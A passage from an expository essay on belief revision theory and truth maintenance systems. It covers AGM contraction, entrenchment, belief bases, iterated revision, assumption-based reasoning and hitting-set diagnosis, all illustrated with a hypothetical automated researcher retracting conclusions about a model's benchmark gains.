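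Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026) proved all the theorems of the 1985 paper again in *Belief Revision Theory*, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. They separate the results by what each assumes about the underlying logic. For example, their proof that a remainder exists whenever p is not a logical truth requires the logic to be compact, meaning that whatever follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them. Linear temporal logic, which can express that something will always or eventually happen, is not compact, and *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) reports that the classical constructions are too weak there to capture Recovery. The theorem therefore does not automatically carry over to a reasoner that works in a richer language.

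### Entrenchment, or what to give up first

The selection function needs some basis for preferring one remainder to another. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their *epistemic entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are in inquiry and explanation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains many things, so a scientist should normally keep it and doubt a single measurement that contradicts it.

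Write p ≤ q when p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q when p is less entrenched. Gärdenfors's ranking has to meet five conditions:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q.
- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q).
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the statements outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ranking.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

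Dominance holds because a reasoner that gives up q must also give up any belief that implies q. Dominance and Conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

If p is not a logical truth, the reasoner contracting by p keeps a belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Suppose the researcher considers leaked test questions the most likely fault, so that p1 is less entrenched than p2 and p3, and that c3 is no more entrenched than p1, since every derivation of c3 uses p1. By Dominance, "c3 or p3" is at least as entrenched as p3 and therefore more entrenched than c3, so the researcher keeps p3. The same argument keeps p2. The researcher must then give up p1, because the three premises together imply c3. The ranking has therefore selected the remainder {p2, p3}. If p1 had been more entrenched than both p2 and p3, the researcher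 would have kept p1 and given up the other two.

A reasoner can't rank the entrenchment of its beliefs by their probability. A conjunction of many likely premises can be unlikely, whereas an entrenchment ranking would make it as secure as the weakest premise. Accepting every statement above a probability threshold fails for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a threshold of 95%, in which two statements are each 96% likely but their conjunction is 94% likely. The reasoner would accept both statements but not their conjunction, so its beliefs would not form a belief set.

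Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory requires such a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. An automated researcher that ranks its conclusions by how useful they have been will also rank highest the ones its later work relies on most, whether or not they are true. An early mistake that has shaped twenty projects would then be among the last things the researcher doubted. Usefulness is a better guide for beliefs that many people have tested independently, such as the laws of physics, than for conclusions that one system has merely reused.

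### Recovery and belief bases

Recovery has well-known counterexamples. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. It seems reasonable to accept this and still have no opinion on whether the child was a son or a daughter. But if the contraction satisfies Recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

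This happens because belief sets contain so many consequences. Someone who believes that Cleopatra had a daughter is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a daughter". That conditional doesn't help to prove that she had a child, so it belongs to every remainder and survives the contraction. When the reader later learns that Cleopatra had a child, the conditional left over from the novel commits them again to the belief that she had a daughter.

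A research agent could make the same mistake with a retracted paper. Suppose the paper was the agent's only evidence that M helps with mathematics and with programming, and the agent now gives up the claim that M helps with at least one of them. Another laboratory then shows that M does help with at least one, without identifying which. An agent that obeyed Recovery would believe both retracted results again.

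Belief bases avoid this. If the reader's base contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a child" means dropping both. The conditional was never a separate entry, so nothing remains to bring them back. Sven Ove Hansson, who developed much of the theory of belief bases, characterised partial meet contraction on them by four postulates. One of these, Relevance, takes the place of Recovery. It allows the reasoner to drop an entry only if the entry could help to imply the unwanted conclusion. More exactly, there must be a subset of the old base that contains everything the reasoner kept and does not imply the conclusion, but would imply it if the dropped entry were added.

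*Kernel contraction* starts from the arguments for the unwanted conclusion rather than from the sets that fail to imply it. A *kernel* for c3 is a set of entries that implies c3 and has no smaller subset that does. The researcher has two, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3}. An *incision function* picks at least one entry from each kernel, and the reasoner removes the entries picked. Removing p1 breaks both kernels. The function could also pick p2 from the first kernel and p1 from the second, leaving only p3. This removes more than necessary, because p2 can't help to produce c3 once p1 is gone. No partial meet contraction gives this result, so kernel contraction is the more permissive method. It is also closer to how a program might search for entries to remove, since a system that records its justifications, such as a truth maintenance system, can trace them back to the kernels.

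Belief bases also distinguish between reasoners that believe the same things for different reasons. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the first belief and the statement that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

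Which beliefs survive a revision therefore depends heavily on what the reasoner counts as an entry. Suppose the researcher lists c1 in its base alongside the three premises. If it later gives up p1 and then p3, c1 stays because it is itself an entry, even though nothing else in the base now supports it. If the base contained only the premises, c1 would disappear. Agents that store conclusions in the same form as premises are in effect including those conclusions in the base.

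### When the newest statement may be the mistake

Success gives the newest input priority over everything the reasoner already believes. This suits a legislature, whose newest law normally overrides older ones, but it is much less suitable for a reasoner that writes its own inputs. The researcher's observation o came from its own training run, and a bad configuration file could have produced it. If the researcher had made that observation first and later derived c3 from a new batch of results, Success would have given c3 priority, even though the evidence would be the same.

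A defender of Success could reply that the researcher is using the wrong input. Camargo notes that the revised beliefs in AGM include the content of the information but not the fact that the reasoner received it. If the researcher entered "the log of this run records no larger gain" instead of "the gain is no larger", it could safely accept the statement, since the log does record this. To derive o, it would also need the premise that the run was sound, which it could doubt like any other premise. This is good practice for an automated researcher, but it moves the decision about o into the entrenchment ranking, so the researcher still has to judge how far to trust its own run.

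*Non-prioritized revision* gives up Success and lets the reasoner reject an input. On a belief base, one version, *semi-revision*, first adds the input and then restores consistency by dropping the input or some older entries. Adding o gives the researcher the temporary base {p1, p2, p3, o}, which has three maximal consistent subsets: {p1, p2, p3}, {p2, p3, o} and {p1, o}. Selecting only {p1, p2, p3} means rejecting the observation. Selecting both {p1, p2, p3} and {p2, p3, o} leaves their intersection, {p2, p3}, so the researcher suspends judgement on both o and p1 and still believes that M beats the baseline. Ordinary revision doesn't allow this outcome because it must accept o. After a single surprising run, suspending judgement is probably the most sensible response until the researcher has repeated the run and checked D for leaked questions.

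A reasoner can add the input first and restore consistency afterwards only if it uses a belief base. The only inconsistent belief set is the set of all statements, so a reasoner that added a contradictory input to its belief set would have no record of what it had believed before. With a belief set, the reasoner can instead decide whether to accept the input before changing anything.

In *credibility-limited revision*, the reasoner revises as usual if the input is credible and otherwise changes nothing. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) lists the postulates for this kind of revision. One requires that a reasoner willing to accept a statement also be willing to accept any more general one. For example, if the researcher is willing to believe that the gain is exactly two points, it must also be willing to believe that the gain is between one and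 three.

An all-or-nothing choice between accepting and ignoring an input is crude. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds an intermediate level. The reasoner accepts a highly credible input and ignores one that isn't credible. For an input in between, it contracts by the input's negation, so it stops denying the input but doesn't accept it. An automated researcher could put its own unrepeated results at this middle level. After seeing o, it would stop predicting a larger gain but would not yet believe that the gain is flat.

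A reasoner can also accept only part of an input. In *selective revision*, it first replaces p with a weaker statement f(p) and then revises its beliefs by f(p). If a report claims that M's gain is flat on five benchmarks and the researcher has rechecked one of them, the researcher might accept the claim for that benchmark alone.

All these methods require someone to decide what is credible, and a bad decision can protect an old error. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), the agent ignores any input that would destabilise its beliefs. This keeps its beliefs consistent, but every stored mistake was once a new input, and an agent that rejects whatever conflicts with its established conclusions will also reject evidence that they are wrong. Whether a researcher should trust the new statement or the old ones depends on how each came about. An entry's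 date and the number of beliefs it would upset are both poor evidence of that.

Credibility limits also don't help a reasoner whose beliefs are already inconsistent. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) shows that no credibility-limited revision exists if the framework allows inconsistent starting beliefs. Keeping the old beliefs, which is meant to be the safe option, would preserve the contradiction.

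### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates place few constraints on a series of revisions. A reasoner's beliefs can be represented by a plausibility ranking of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The reasoner believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. After revising by p, it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where p is true. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that this procedure matches the eight postulates exactly. But the procedure determines only which worlds are most plausible after the revision. The next revision also depends on how the other worlds rank, which the postulates don't specify.

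Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | Learning something specific makes an earlier, vaguer input irrelevant |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | Learning something that contradicts an earlier input cancels it completely |
| DP3 | If K ∗ q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q implies p | If q alone would lead the reasoner to believe p, then learning p first does not prevent this |
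| DP4 | If K ∗ q does not imply ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q does not imply ¬p | If q alone would not lead the reasoner to reject p, then learning p first does not cause it to |

DP2 matters most after a false alarm. Suppose the researcher accepts o, gives up p1 and concludes that training data leaked into D. It then discovers that the run was faulty, repeats it properly and finds a larger gain, as c3 predicted. The AGM postulates alone would let it keep believing in the leak, which is compatible with a larger gain, even though its only reason for that belief was the faulty run. DP2 requires the researcher to end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never accepted o. Because its original belief set already contained c3, it gets that whole set back, including p1.

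DP2 can also cancel beliefs that the new evidence has no bearing on. Suppose the researcher believes D is clean and the scoring script is right, then accepts a report that D is contaminated and the script has a bug. A later check shows that D is clean. This contradicts the report as a whole, so under DP2 the researcher must return to its original beliefs and stop believing in the bug, even though the check had nothing to do with the script. Entering the two claims as separate inputs avoids this particular result.

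Reasonable methods can satisfy all four postulates and still disagree. Suppose the researcher considers a leak and a bug equally unlikely, and both together less likely still. It learns first that there is a leak and then that there is a bug. *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible leak world to the front of the ranking. The world with a bug and no leak still ranks above the world with both, so when the researcher learns of the bug, it stops believing in the leak. *Lexicographic revision* moves every leak world ahead of every world without one, so the researcher ends up believing in both faults. The second result is better here, because finding a bug is no evidence against a leak. But lexicographic revision gives every new input the same strong priority, which is dangerous if the input may be wrong.

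The theory of revision also assumes that the world stays the same. If D's maintainers replace its questions in June, "D contains no training data" may be false in July even though it was true when the researcher recorded it in March. Logicians call changing beliefs to match a changed world *updating*. One way to do this is to attach a time to each statement, so that the researcher can keep the March entry and add a new one for July.

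### The cost of revision

A program can't list the members of an infinite belief set, so working systems use finite bases or other compact descriptions. Even a finite base may have too many remainders to list. Suppose an unwanted conclusion follows from any of 20 separate pairs of premises. To block it, the reasoner must drop one premise from each pair, so a base of 40 entries has 2²⁰ remainders, or just over a million.

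In *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues (2020) measured the difficulty more exactly. They represent a ranking of worlds as a list of layers, each described by one formula, with the most plausible layer first. To revise by p, a program finds the first layer compatible with p and takes that layer's formula together with p as the revised beliefs. It can find the layer by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 layers. One more test determines whether a given statement follows from the revised beliefs. Each test is a satisfiability problem, like 3-SAT but without the limit of three variables per condition, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Deciding what follows from the revised beliefs is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers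 to a logarithmic number of satisfiability problems.

Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, which is somewhat less difficult. The exact difficulty depends on how the reasoner represents its beliefs and selects among the remainders. For instance, if it accepts only what follows from every remainder of a finite base, the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than both.

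These are worst cases, and modern programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly. Schwind and colleagues tested seven methods of belief change with such programs and found them feasible on bases of significant size. One revision at most doubles the number of layers, which is manageable, but ten could multiply the number by 1,024, so a reasoner that revises every day may have to merge layers and lose some of its ranking. The tests also start from formulas, whereas an agent that keeps its conclusions as English notes must first work out which notes contradict each other. A mistake there would give the revision procedure the wrong problem.

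## Truth maintenance systems and how they retract dependent results

The AGM postulates limit what a reasoner may give up, but a belief set doesn't record how the reasoner reached its beliefs. A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps such a record. When the researcher drops a premise, the program follows the recorded justifications forward to find conclusions that have lost their support. When a contradiction appears, it follows them backward to the premises that might be at fault. Jon Doyle described an influential early system in 1979. The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because the program never checks whether anything is true, and Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name".

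### Doyle's system

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a reasoning program of this type as having two parts. The problem solver contains the subject knowledge and draws the inferences. The truth maintenance system records each inference and determines which statements to accept. Suppose the problem solver infers that M is reliable because M passed a test and every method that passes the test is reliable. The truth maintenance system receives three symbols and a link from two of them to the third. It doesn't use the symbols' meanings, so the same truth maintenance system works for geometry and for psychology.

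Each statement has a *node*, which is IN if the system currently believes the statement and OUT if it does not. OUT does not mean false, because a statement and its negation have separate nodes. If both are OUT, the system treats the statement as neither true nor false. Doyle's system can therefore stop believing a statement (contraction) without starting to believe its negation (revision).

A justification in this system has two lists. It is valid when every node on its *in-list* is IN and every node on its *out-list* is OUT, so a justification with two empty lists is always valid. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list lets the researcher accept a statement as long as there is no known reason to doubt it. For example, p1 can have an empty in-list and an out-list containing only d1, "there is reason to doubt p1". The system then accepts p1 until d1 becomes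 IN. Doyle called a node an *assumption* if its current support is a justification with a non-empty out-list.

The hypothetical researcher's store looks like this in Doyle's notation:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| p1: benchmark D contains no training data | empty | d1 |
| p2: the scoring script is right | empty | d2 |
| p3: a separate replication favoured M | empty | d3 |
| c1: M beats the baseline | p1, p2 | empty |
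| c1 again, by another route | p3 | empty |
| c2: M's gain grows with model size | c1, p1 | empty |
| c3: the gain will be larger at the next size | c2 | empty |

Suppose the researcher finds an apparent bug in the scoring script and gives d2 a justification. Node p2 goes OUT, and the system follows the links from p2 to c1. The justification from p1 and p2 has failed, but the one from p3 is still valid, so c1 stays IN and the system records p3 as its current support. Nodes c2 and c3 don't change. If the other laboratory then withdraws its replication, d3 comes IN and p3 goes OUT. Now c1 has no valid justification, so it goes OUT, followed by c2 and c3. The node for "the replication went against M" stays OUT, because nobody has given a reason to believe it.

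The system keeps the failed justifications. If the bug turns out to be harmless and the researcher withdraws the reason for d2, p2 comes back IN, and so do c1, c2 and c3. The researcher does not need to repeat any of the inferences.

#### The ban on circular support

Suppose the researcher also inferred from c1 that M learns more general features (c4), and later cited c4 as another reason to believe c1. When p2 and p3 both go OUT, c1 and c4 still justify each other, so each looks well supported if the system examines it alone.

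Doyle's system rules this out by requiring a chain of valid justifications that starts outside the loop. When relabeling, it first clears the labels of every node the change might affect, then marks a node IN only when it can build the node's support from nodes it has already settled. Neither c1 nor c4 can come back IN, because each would need the other to come back first. The same rule would stop an agent from counting a reproduced error as independent confirmation, if the agent had recorded where the second version came from.

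Out-lists can also create loops. If two nodes each have the other on their out-list, the system can believe either one but not both, and the justifications don't determine which. If a node's only justification has the node itself on its out-list, no labelling works, because the node would have to be IN whenever it was OUT. De Kleer notes that this second kind of loop can make the program run forever and that detecting it takes a lot of computation.

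### From a contradiction back to its causes

A simple search program that reaches a dead end undoes its most recent choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the problem. De Kleer illustrates the unnecessary work this causes with a puzzle involving three two-way choices. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 lengthy calculations. Undoing the latest choice at each dead end takes 14, of which eight are avoidable. *Dependency-directed backtracking* avoids most of the unnecessary work by using the recorded justifications to return to a choice that contributed to the dead end.

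When the researcher observes that the gain is no larger at the next size, it enters this observation as o, with two empty lists. It also enters a justification from o and c3 to a special node that represents a contradiction. That node comes IN, so the system traces its support backward through c3 and c2 to c1 and p1. If c1 currently rests on p1 and p2, the trail ends at those two assumptions. It does not reach p3, because the justification that includes p3 is not the one currently supporting c1.

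The system now picks a culprit. If it picks p2, it adds a justification for d2 from p1 and o. This justification means that if p1 and o are both right, there is reason to doubt p2. Adding it makes p2 go OUT, but c1 switches to its support from p3, c3 stays IN, and the contradiction remains. The new trail ends at p1 and p3.

If the system now rejects p1, it adds a justification for d1 from p3 and o, which makes p1 OUT. The earlier reason to doubt p2 depended on p1, so that reason no longer holds, and p2 comes back IN. The researcher ends up believing p2, p3 and c1. If the system had rejected p3 instead, p1 would have stayed IN, but p2, p3 and all three conclusions would have been OUT.

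Both results are consistent, and which one the researcher gets depends on which culprit the system happens to pick. De Kleer objected that such a system considers only one consistent state at a time, so a problem solver can't easily compare two explanations. Resolving one contradiction often creates another, and a node may switch between IN and OUT many times before the labels settle.

### De Kleer's assumption-based system

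De Kleer wrote that the assumption-based system "was born out of frustration". He had been building programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts the measurements, and looks for the assumptions behind any wrong prediction. It has to consider several incompatible assumptions at once, which Doyle's system doesn't allow.

De Kleer's solution was to replace the IN or OUT mark with a list of the circumstances in which a statement holds. An *assumption* in his system is a premise that the reasoner is prepared to give up, such as p1. An *environment* for a statement is a set of assumptions from which one can derive it. The statement's *label* is a list of environments that meets four conditions:

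- **Sound:** the statement follows from every environment in the label.
- **Complete:** every consistent set of assumptions that implies the statement contains at least one environment in the label.
- **Minimal:** no environment in the label contains another.
- **Consistent:** no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.

Together, these conditions ensure that a statement holds under a given consistent set of assumptions exactly when that set contains one of the environments in the statement's label. The program can check this very quickly by comparing sets, without repeating any reasoning.

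#### Updating the labels

When the problem solver adds a justification, the system updates the labels as follows:

1. For each of the conclusion's justifications, take one environment from the label of every statement it uses, and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Delete any merged set that contains another one or that contains a known contradiction.
3. If the resulting label is the same as before, stop.
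4. If the conclusion is the contradiction node, record each of its environments as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions known to lead to a contradiction. Remove every environment that contains a nogood from every label.
5. Otherwise, repeat the procedure for each conclusion that uses the changed statement.

The procedure always finishes, because a finite number of assumptions allows only a finite number of environments.

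In the running example, each premise starts with a label containing only itself. Conclusion c1 gets {p1, p2} from one justification and {p3} from the other. To label c2, the system merges each of these sets with {p1}, which gives {p1, p2} and {p1, p3}. Conclusion c3 depends only on c2, so it gets the same label.

Step 2 matters when a conclusion uses the same premises more than once. Suppose the researcher infers from c1 and c2 together that M deserves a larger trial. Merging their labels gives {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} and two copies of {p1, p2, p3}. The system deletes both copies because either smaller set is enough to support the conclusion.

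Circular reasoning needs no special treatment here. If the researcher infers c4 from c1 and then c1 from c4, c4 gets c1's label. The second inference produces only environments already in that label, so the update stops.

#### What happens after the failed prediction

Suppose the researcher takes o as given, so it holds under any assumptions. Since c3 contradicts o, both of c3's environments become nogoods.

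| Conclusion | Label before o | Label after o |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | {p1, p2}, {p3} | {p3} |
| c2 | {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} | empty |
| c3 | {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} | empty |

The inference from p1 and p2 to c1 is as good as before, but the system deletes the environment {p1, p2} because p1 and p2 can't both be true given o.

The system has not identified which assumption is wrong. The largest consistent sets of assumptions are now {p1} and {p2, p3}, the same two remainders that the AGM construction found. The researcher can examine both and meanwhile continue any project that uses neither nogood. De Kleer argued that conclusions unaffected by a contradiction remain useful. Earlier systems required consistency because working out which conclusions were affected took a lot of computation, but the labels already contain that information.

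But taking o as given is risky. If a bad configuration file caused the flat gain, the researcher will have to remove o and the nogoods that came from it. The system would then have to restore any larger nogoods it had discarded as redundant, and it might have to recompute every label. De Kleer's paper includes a procedure for removing justifications directly but calls using it "a bad idea".

The better method is to enter o as an assumption too. The nogoods are then {p1, p2, o} and {p1, p3, o}, and all three conclusions keep their original labels. If the training run proves faulty, the researcher declares {o} a nogood, and every conclusion is still available. An automated researcher should probably treat all its experimental results this way, since any of them could be wrong.

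### Finding culprits with hitting sets

With o taken as given, the nogoods {p1, p2} and {p1, p3} are also the kernels of c3. As in kernel contraction, the researcher has to drop at least one assumption from each. A *hitting set* is a set of assumptions that contains at least one from each nogood, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets here are {p1} and {p2, p3}. Dropping p1 preserves c1, because p3 still supports it, whereas dropping p2 and p3 loses all three conclusions.

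Engineers solve the same problem when they look for broken parts. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, represents a machine as a set of components and a logical description of how each behaves when it works. A *conflict set* is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observation. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components that can be assumed faulty, with the rest assumed working, without contradicting the observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, which are the minimal sets that include at least one component from every conflict set. If a diagnosis missed a conflict set, it would assume that all the components in that set work, which the observation rules out.

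One of Reiter's examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it gives 1 and 0. The wrong sum digit means that gates X1 and X2 can't both be working. The wrong carry digit means that X1, A2 and O1 can't all be working. The possible diagnoses are that X1 is faulty, that both X2 and A2 are, or that both X2 and O1 are. In the researcher's store, premises take the place of gates.

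Reiter's method for finding hitting sets builds a tree. In the researcher's case, it could start with the nogood {p1, p2} and make a branch for each member. The p1 branch ends there because p1 is in both nogoods. But p2 is not in {p1, p3}, so the p2 branch splits into p1 and p3. The program abandons {p2, p1} because it contains the finished answer {p1}, and keeps {p2, p3}. The tree grows one level at a time, so the program finds smaller explanations first and can stop when larger ones seem too unlikely. It also searches for a new conflict only when it needs one, which saves calls to a theorem prover.

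#### Ranking the possible culprits

Hitting sets show which repairs are possible, not which is most likely to be right. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, combined the assumption-based system with each component's probability of failure. The same approach works for the researcher. Suppose p1 has a 5% chance of being wrong, p2 a 2% chance and p3 a 10% chance, all independent. Before the researcher considers o, the probabilities are:

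- only p1 is wrong: 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.0441
- only p2 and p3 are wrong: 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0019

The first explanation is about 23 times as likely. Accepting o leaves only the combinations in which p1 is wrong, which have a total probability of 0.05, and the one in which only p2 and p3 are wrong. The probability that p1 is wrong rises from 5% to 0.05 / 0.0519, or about 96%. This calculation assumes that a flat gain is equally likely under all the remaining combinations, which a more careful researcher would check.

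Reiter notes that single faults are usually more likely than multiple ones because components normally fail independently. But the smallest repair is not always the most likely to be correct. If p1 had less than about a 0.23% chance of being wrong, the researcher should suspect p2 and p3 instead. Faults can also share a cause. If the other laboratory had used the researcher's scoring script, one bug could make both p2 and p3 wrong. The probability that only those two are wrong could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the probability that only p1 is wrong would be less than three times that.

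The ranking also depends on how much the researcher trusts o. If the training run had more than a 5% chance of being wrong, "only the run is wrong" would be more likely than "only p1 is wrong". New experiments often fail at least that frequently, so repeating the run may be a better first step than searching D for leaked questions.

De Kleer and Williams's program also uses the probabilities to choose the next measurement, picking the one that should leave the least uncertainty about which parts are faulty. If the researcher takes o as given, the most informative check is on p3, assuming that every check takes the same effort and gives a definite answer. The researcher is already 96% sure that p1 is wrong, so checking it would probably reveal nothing new. There is about a 13% chance that p3 is wrong, and the result matters because c1 now depends on p3 alone.

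The method can also treat an inference as a possible source of the contradiction. De Kleer and Williams list "steps in a logical inference" among the possible parts of a model. The researcher could add an assumption, s, that the trend in c2 continues to the next size, and derive c3 from s and c2 together. Dropping s would then be a third minimal repair, one that preserves both c1 and c2. If s had a 20% chance of being wrong, which is reasonable for an extrapolation, an error in s alone would be almost five times as likely as an error in p1 alone.

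### The size of labels

Labels can become very long. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 intermediate results, each of which follows from either of two premises that nothing else uses. The store contains only 40 premises and 41 justifications. But each environment for the conclusion must include one premise from each of the 20 pairs, so the conclusion's label has 2²⁰ environments, just over a million. Doyle's system would store only the justifications and one current support for each node.

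De Kleer acknowledged that *n* assumptions allow 2ⁿ environments but reported that the system was practical even with about 1,000 assumptions. In the problems he had in mind, small nogoods rule out most combinations early, and it takes some ingenuity to construct a really bad case. This may be less true of research, because well-supported scientific conclusions tend to have many alternative grounds with few contradictions among them, which makes labels grow. Later programmers compressed the labels, which saves space but makes some questions slower to answer.

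### Contraction in linear time

A researcher who only wants to remove a conclusion, and doesn't need to compare every possible repair, can avoid long labels. In *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, Alechina, Jago and Logan give a fast method for a reasoner that stores simple claims and their negations and derives new ones with fixed if-then rules. Each claim has one list of the justifications that support it and another of those that use it.

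To contract by a claim A, the program does three things:

1. It removes every justification that uses A.
2. It goes through the justifications for A. If a justification has premises, the program contracts by the weakest of them in the same way. If it has none, the program simply removes it.
3. It deletes A.

This takes O(*kr* + *n*) time for *n* stored claims and *r* justifications with at most *k* premises each, because each justification appears in at most *k* + 1 lists and the program removes each entry only once. For 100,000 claims and 200,000 justifications with up to five premises each, *kr* + *n* is 1.1 million, which is little work for a modern computer.

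Alechina and colleagues proved that this operation satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except Recovery. If the researcher contracts by c3 and then accepts c3 again, it does not regain the premise it gave up. This failure matters little, given the counterexamples to Recovery.

The speed comes from restricting the logic. The reasoner can apply its rules but can't, for example, argue by cases. If it has the rules "if A then B" and "if not-A then B", it can't conclude B until it accepts A or accepts not-A. This restriction lets it find contradictions by looking for a claim stored alongside its negation, and so avoid the hard satisfiability problems that slow down full AGM revision. Its beliefs still include everything that follows from them, but only under the weaker logic.

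#### How the weakest premise affects the result

The program can rank claims by strength before it contracts. A justification is as strong as its weakest premise, and a claim is as strong as its strongest justification. Suppose the researcher scores p1 at 95, p2 at 98 and p3 at 90, to match their chances of being right. The justification for c1 from p1 and p2 then scores 95 and the one from p3 scores 90, so c1 scores 95.

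To contract by c3, the program must contract by c2 and therefore by either c1 or p1, which tie at 95. If the program picks p1, the researcher keeps p2, p3 and c1. If it picks c1, it has to break both of c1's justifications, so it drops p1 and p3 and keeps only p2. The second outcome is clearly worse, and how the program breaks the tie determines which one occurs.

Alechina and colleagues prove that the program removes a set of claims with the least possible worth, but they define a set's worth as the strength of its strongest member. Every successful contraction must remove c3, so no removed set can be worth less than 95. Both outcomes above reach that minimum. Finding the smallest set of claims to remove takes exponential time in general, and the fast method isn't designed to do so.

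The basic version keeps conclusions that have lost all their justifications, much as a belief base keeps c1 when c1 is one of its entries. A variant also follows the links forward and deletes any claim that has lost its last justification. It has the same O(*kr* + *n*) bound and behaves more like Doyle's system.

Revision is less straightforward because, under this weak logic, giving up the negation of a statement does not guarantee that the reasoner can add the statement consistently, so the Levi identity fails. Alechina and colleagues instead add the new claim, apply all the rules, and then contract by the weaker member of each contradictory pair. This can remove the new claim itself, which violates the AGM postulate of Success. If the researcher scored o at 80 because it came from a single run, the program would drop o and keep c3, which scores 95. Being able to reject new claims may be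 an advantage for a reasoner that produces its own observations.

### Delete-and-rederive in databases

Database programmers face the same problem when they store the answer to a query. A *view* is a table derived from other tables, and a stored view can become wrong when the underlying data changes. Recomputing the whole view after every change is usually wasteful. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes two ways to update only the affected rows.

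One method is to count the alternative derivations of each row. If the researcher's store were a database, c1 would have a count of two. Deleting p1 would reduce that count to one, so c1 would stay, while the counts for c2 and c3 would fall to zero. Counting takes little computation, but it fails when derivations are circular. If c1 and c4 support each other, each keeps a count of at least one even after all the premises are deleted.

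*Maintaining Views Incrementally* offers *delete-and-rederive* for views that can contain such loops. The program deletes more rows than necessary, then restores the ones it can still derive. If the researcher drops p1, the program deletes c1, c2 and c3, because they all depended on p1 directly or indirectly. It then restores c1, which p3 still implies. It can't restore c2, which needs p1, or c3, which needs c2. It would restore a circular pair such as c1 and c4 only if one of them had support from outside the loop.

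This is essentially how Doyle's system relabels its nodes. The main difference is that a database user has already decided which row to delete, so the program doesn't have to work out what to retract.

The method can delete many conclusions unnecessarily. If a quarter of a premise's descendants lost their support, similar to the share that needed repair in Chae and colleagues' simulations, the program would delete four conclusions for every one that had to go, then restore the other three. A database can do this with little computation by rerunning a query. For a researcher, rederiving a conclusion could mean repeating an experiment, unless the store has kept the other justifications and the program can check whether they still hold.

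### Missing links and bad inferences

None of these programs can follow an unrecorded link. Suppose c1 also depends on the two models having had the same amount of training, but the researcher didn't record this. If the researcher later learns that M had twice as much, the system will find nothing to retract. Failing to record alternative support causes the opposite mistake. If the researcher hadn't recorded that p3 supports c1, the system would retract c1 along with p1. This second error is easier to notice because a useful conclusion disappears and somebody may ask why, whereas after the first error c1 stays in the store.

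The recorded links work only if the program recognises when two entries mean the same thing. De Kleer warned that many of the system's advantages disappear if the problem solver creates a new node every time it derives something. An agent that writes notes in English might store "M beats the baseline" in one project and "the baseline does worse than M" in another. If these have separate nodes, retracting one leaves the other in place. Developers who have recently revived these methods for language-model memories must solve this problem before any of the algorithms can help.

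Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, had practical difficulties long before that. In the German workshop report *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, Paulokat (1992) wrote that the theory seemed to have great potential but that "a lot of problems arise" when programmers try to connect reason maintenance to a problem solver. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to treat as an assumption. De Kleer left that decision to the problem solver or its designer and admitted that it can be hard.

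The systems also accept every inference they receive. If the researcher concludes from two model sizes that M's gain grows with size, the program records c2 just as it would record a mathematical proof. De Kleer's justifications include a description of the inference, so a researcher who found a fault in its statistical code could search for every conclusion that used that code. It could also attach an assumption to each inference, like s in the extrapolation to c3, and withdraw the ones it came to distrust. But someone has to find the fault first, and until then a conclusion drawn from true premises by a bad inference stays IN if no observation contradicts it.

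## Whether a reasoner should keep its reasons

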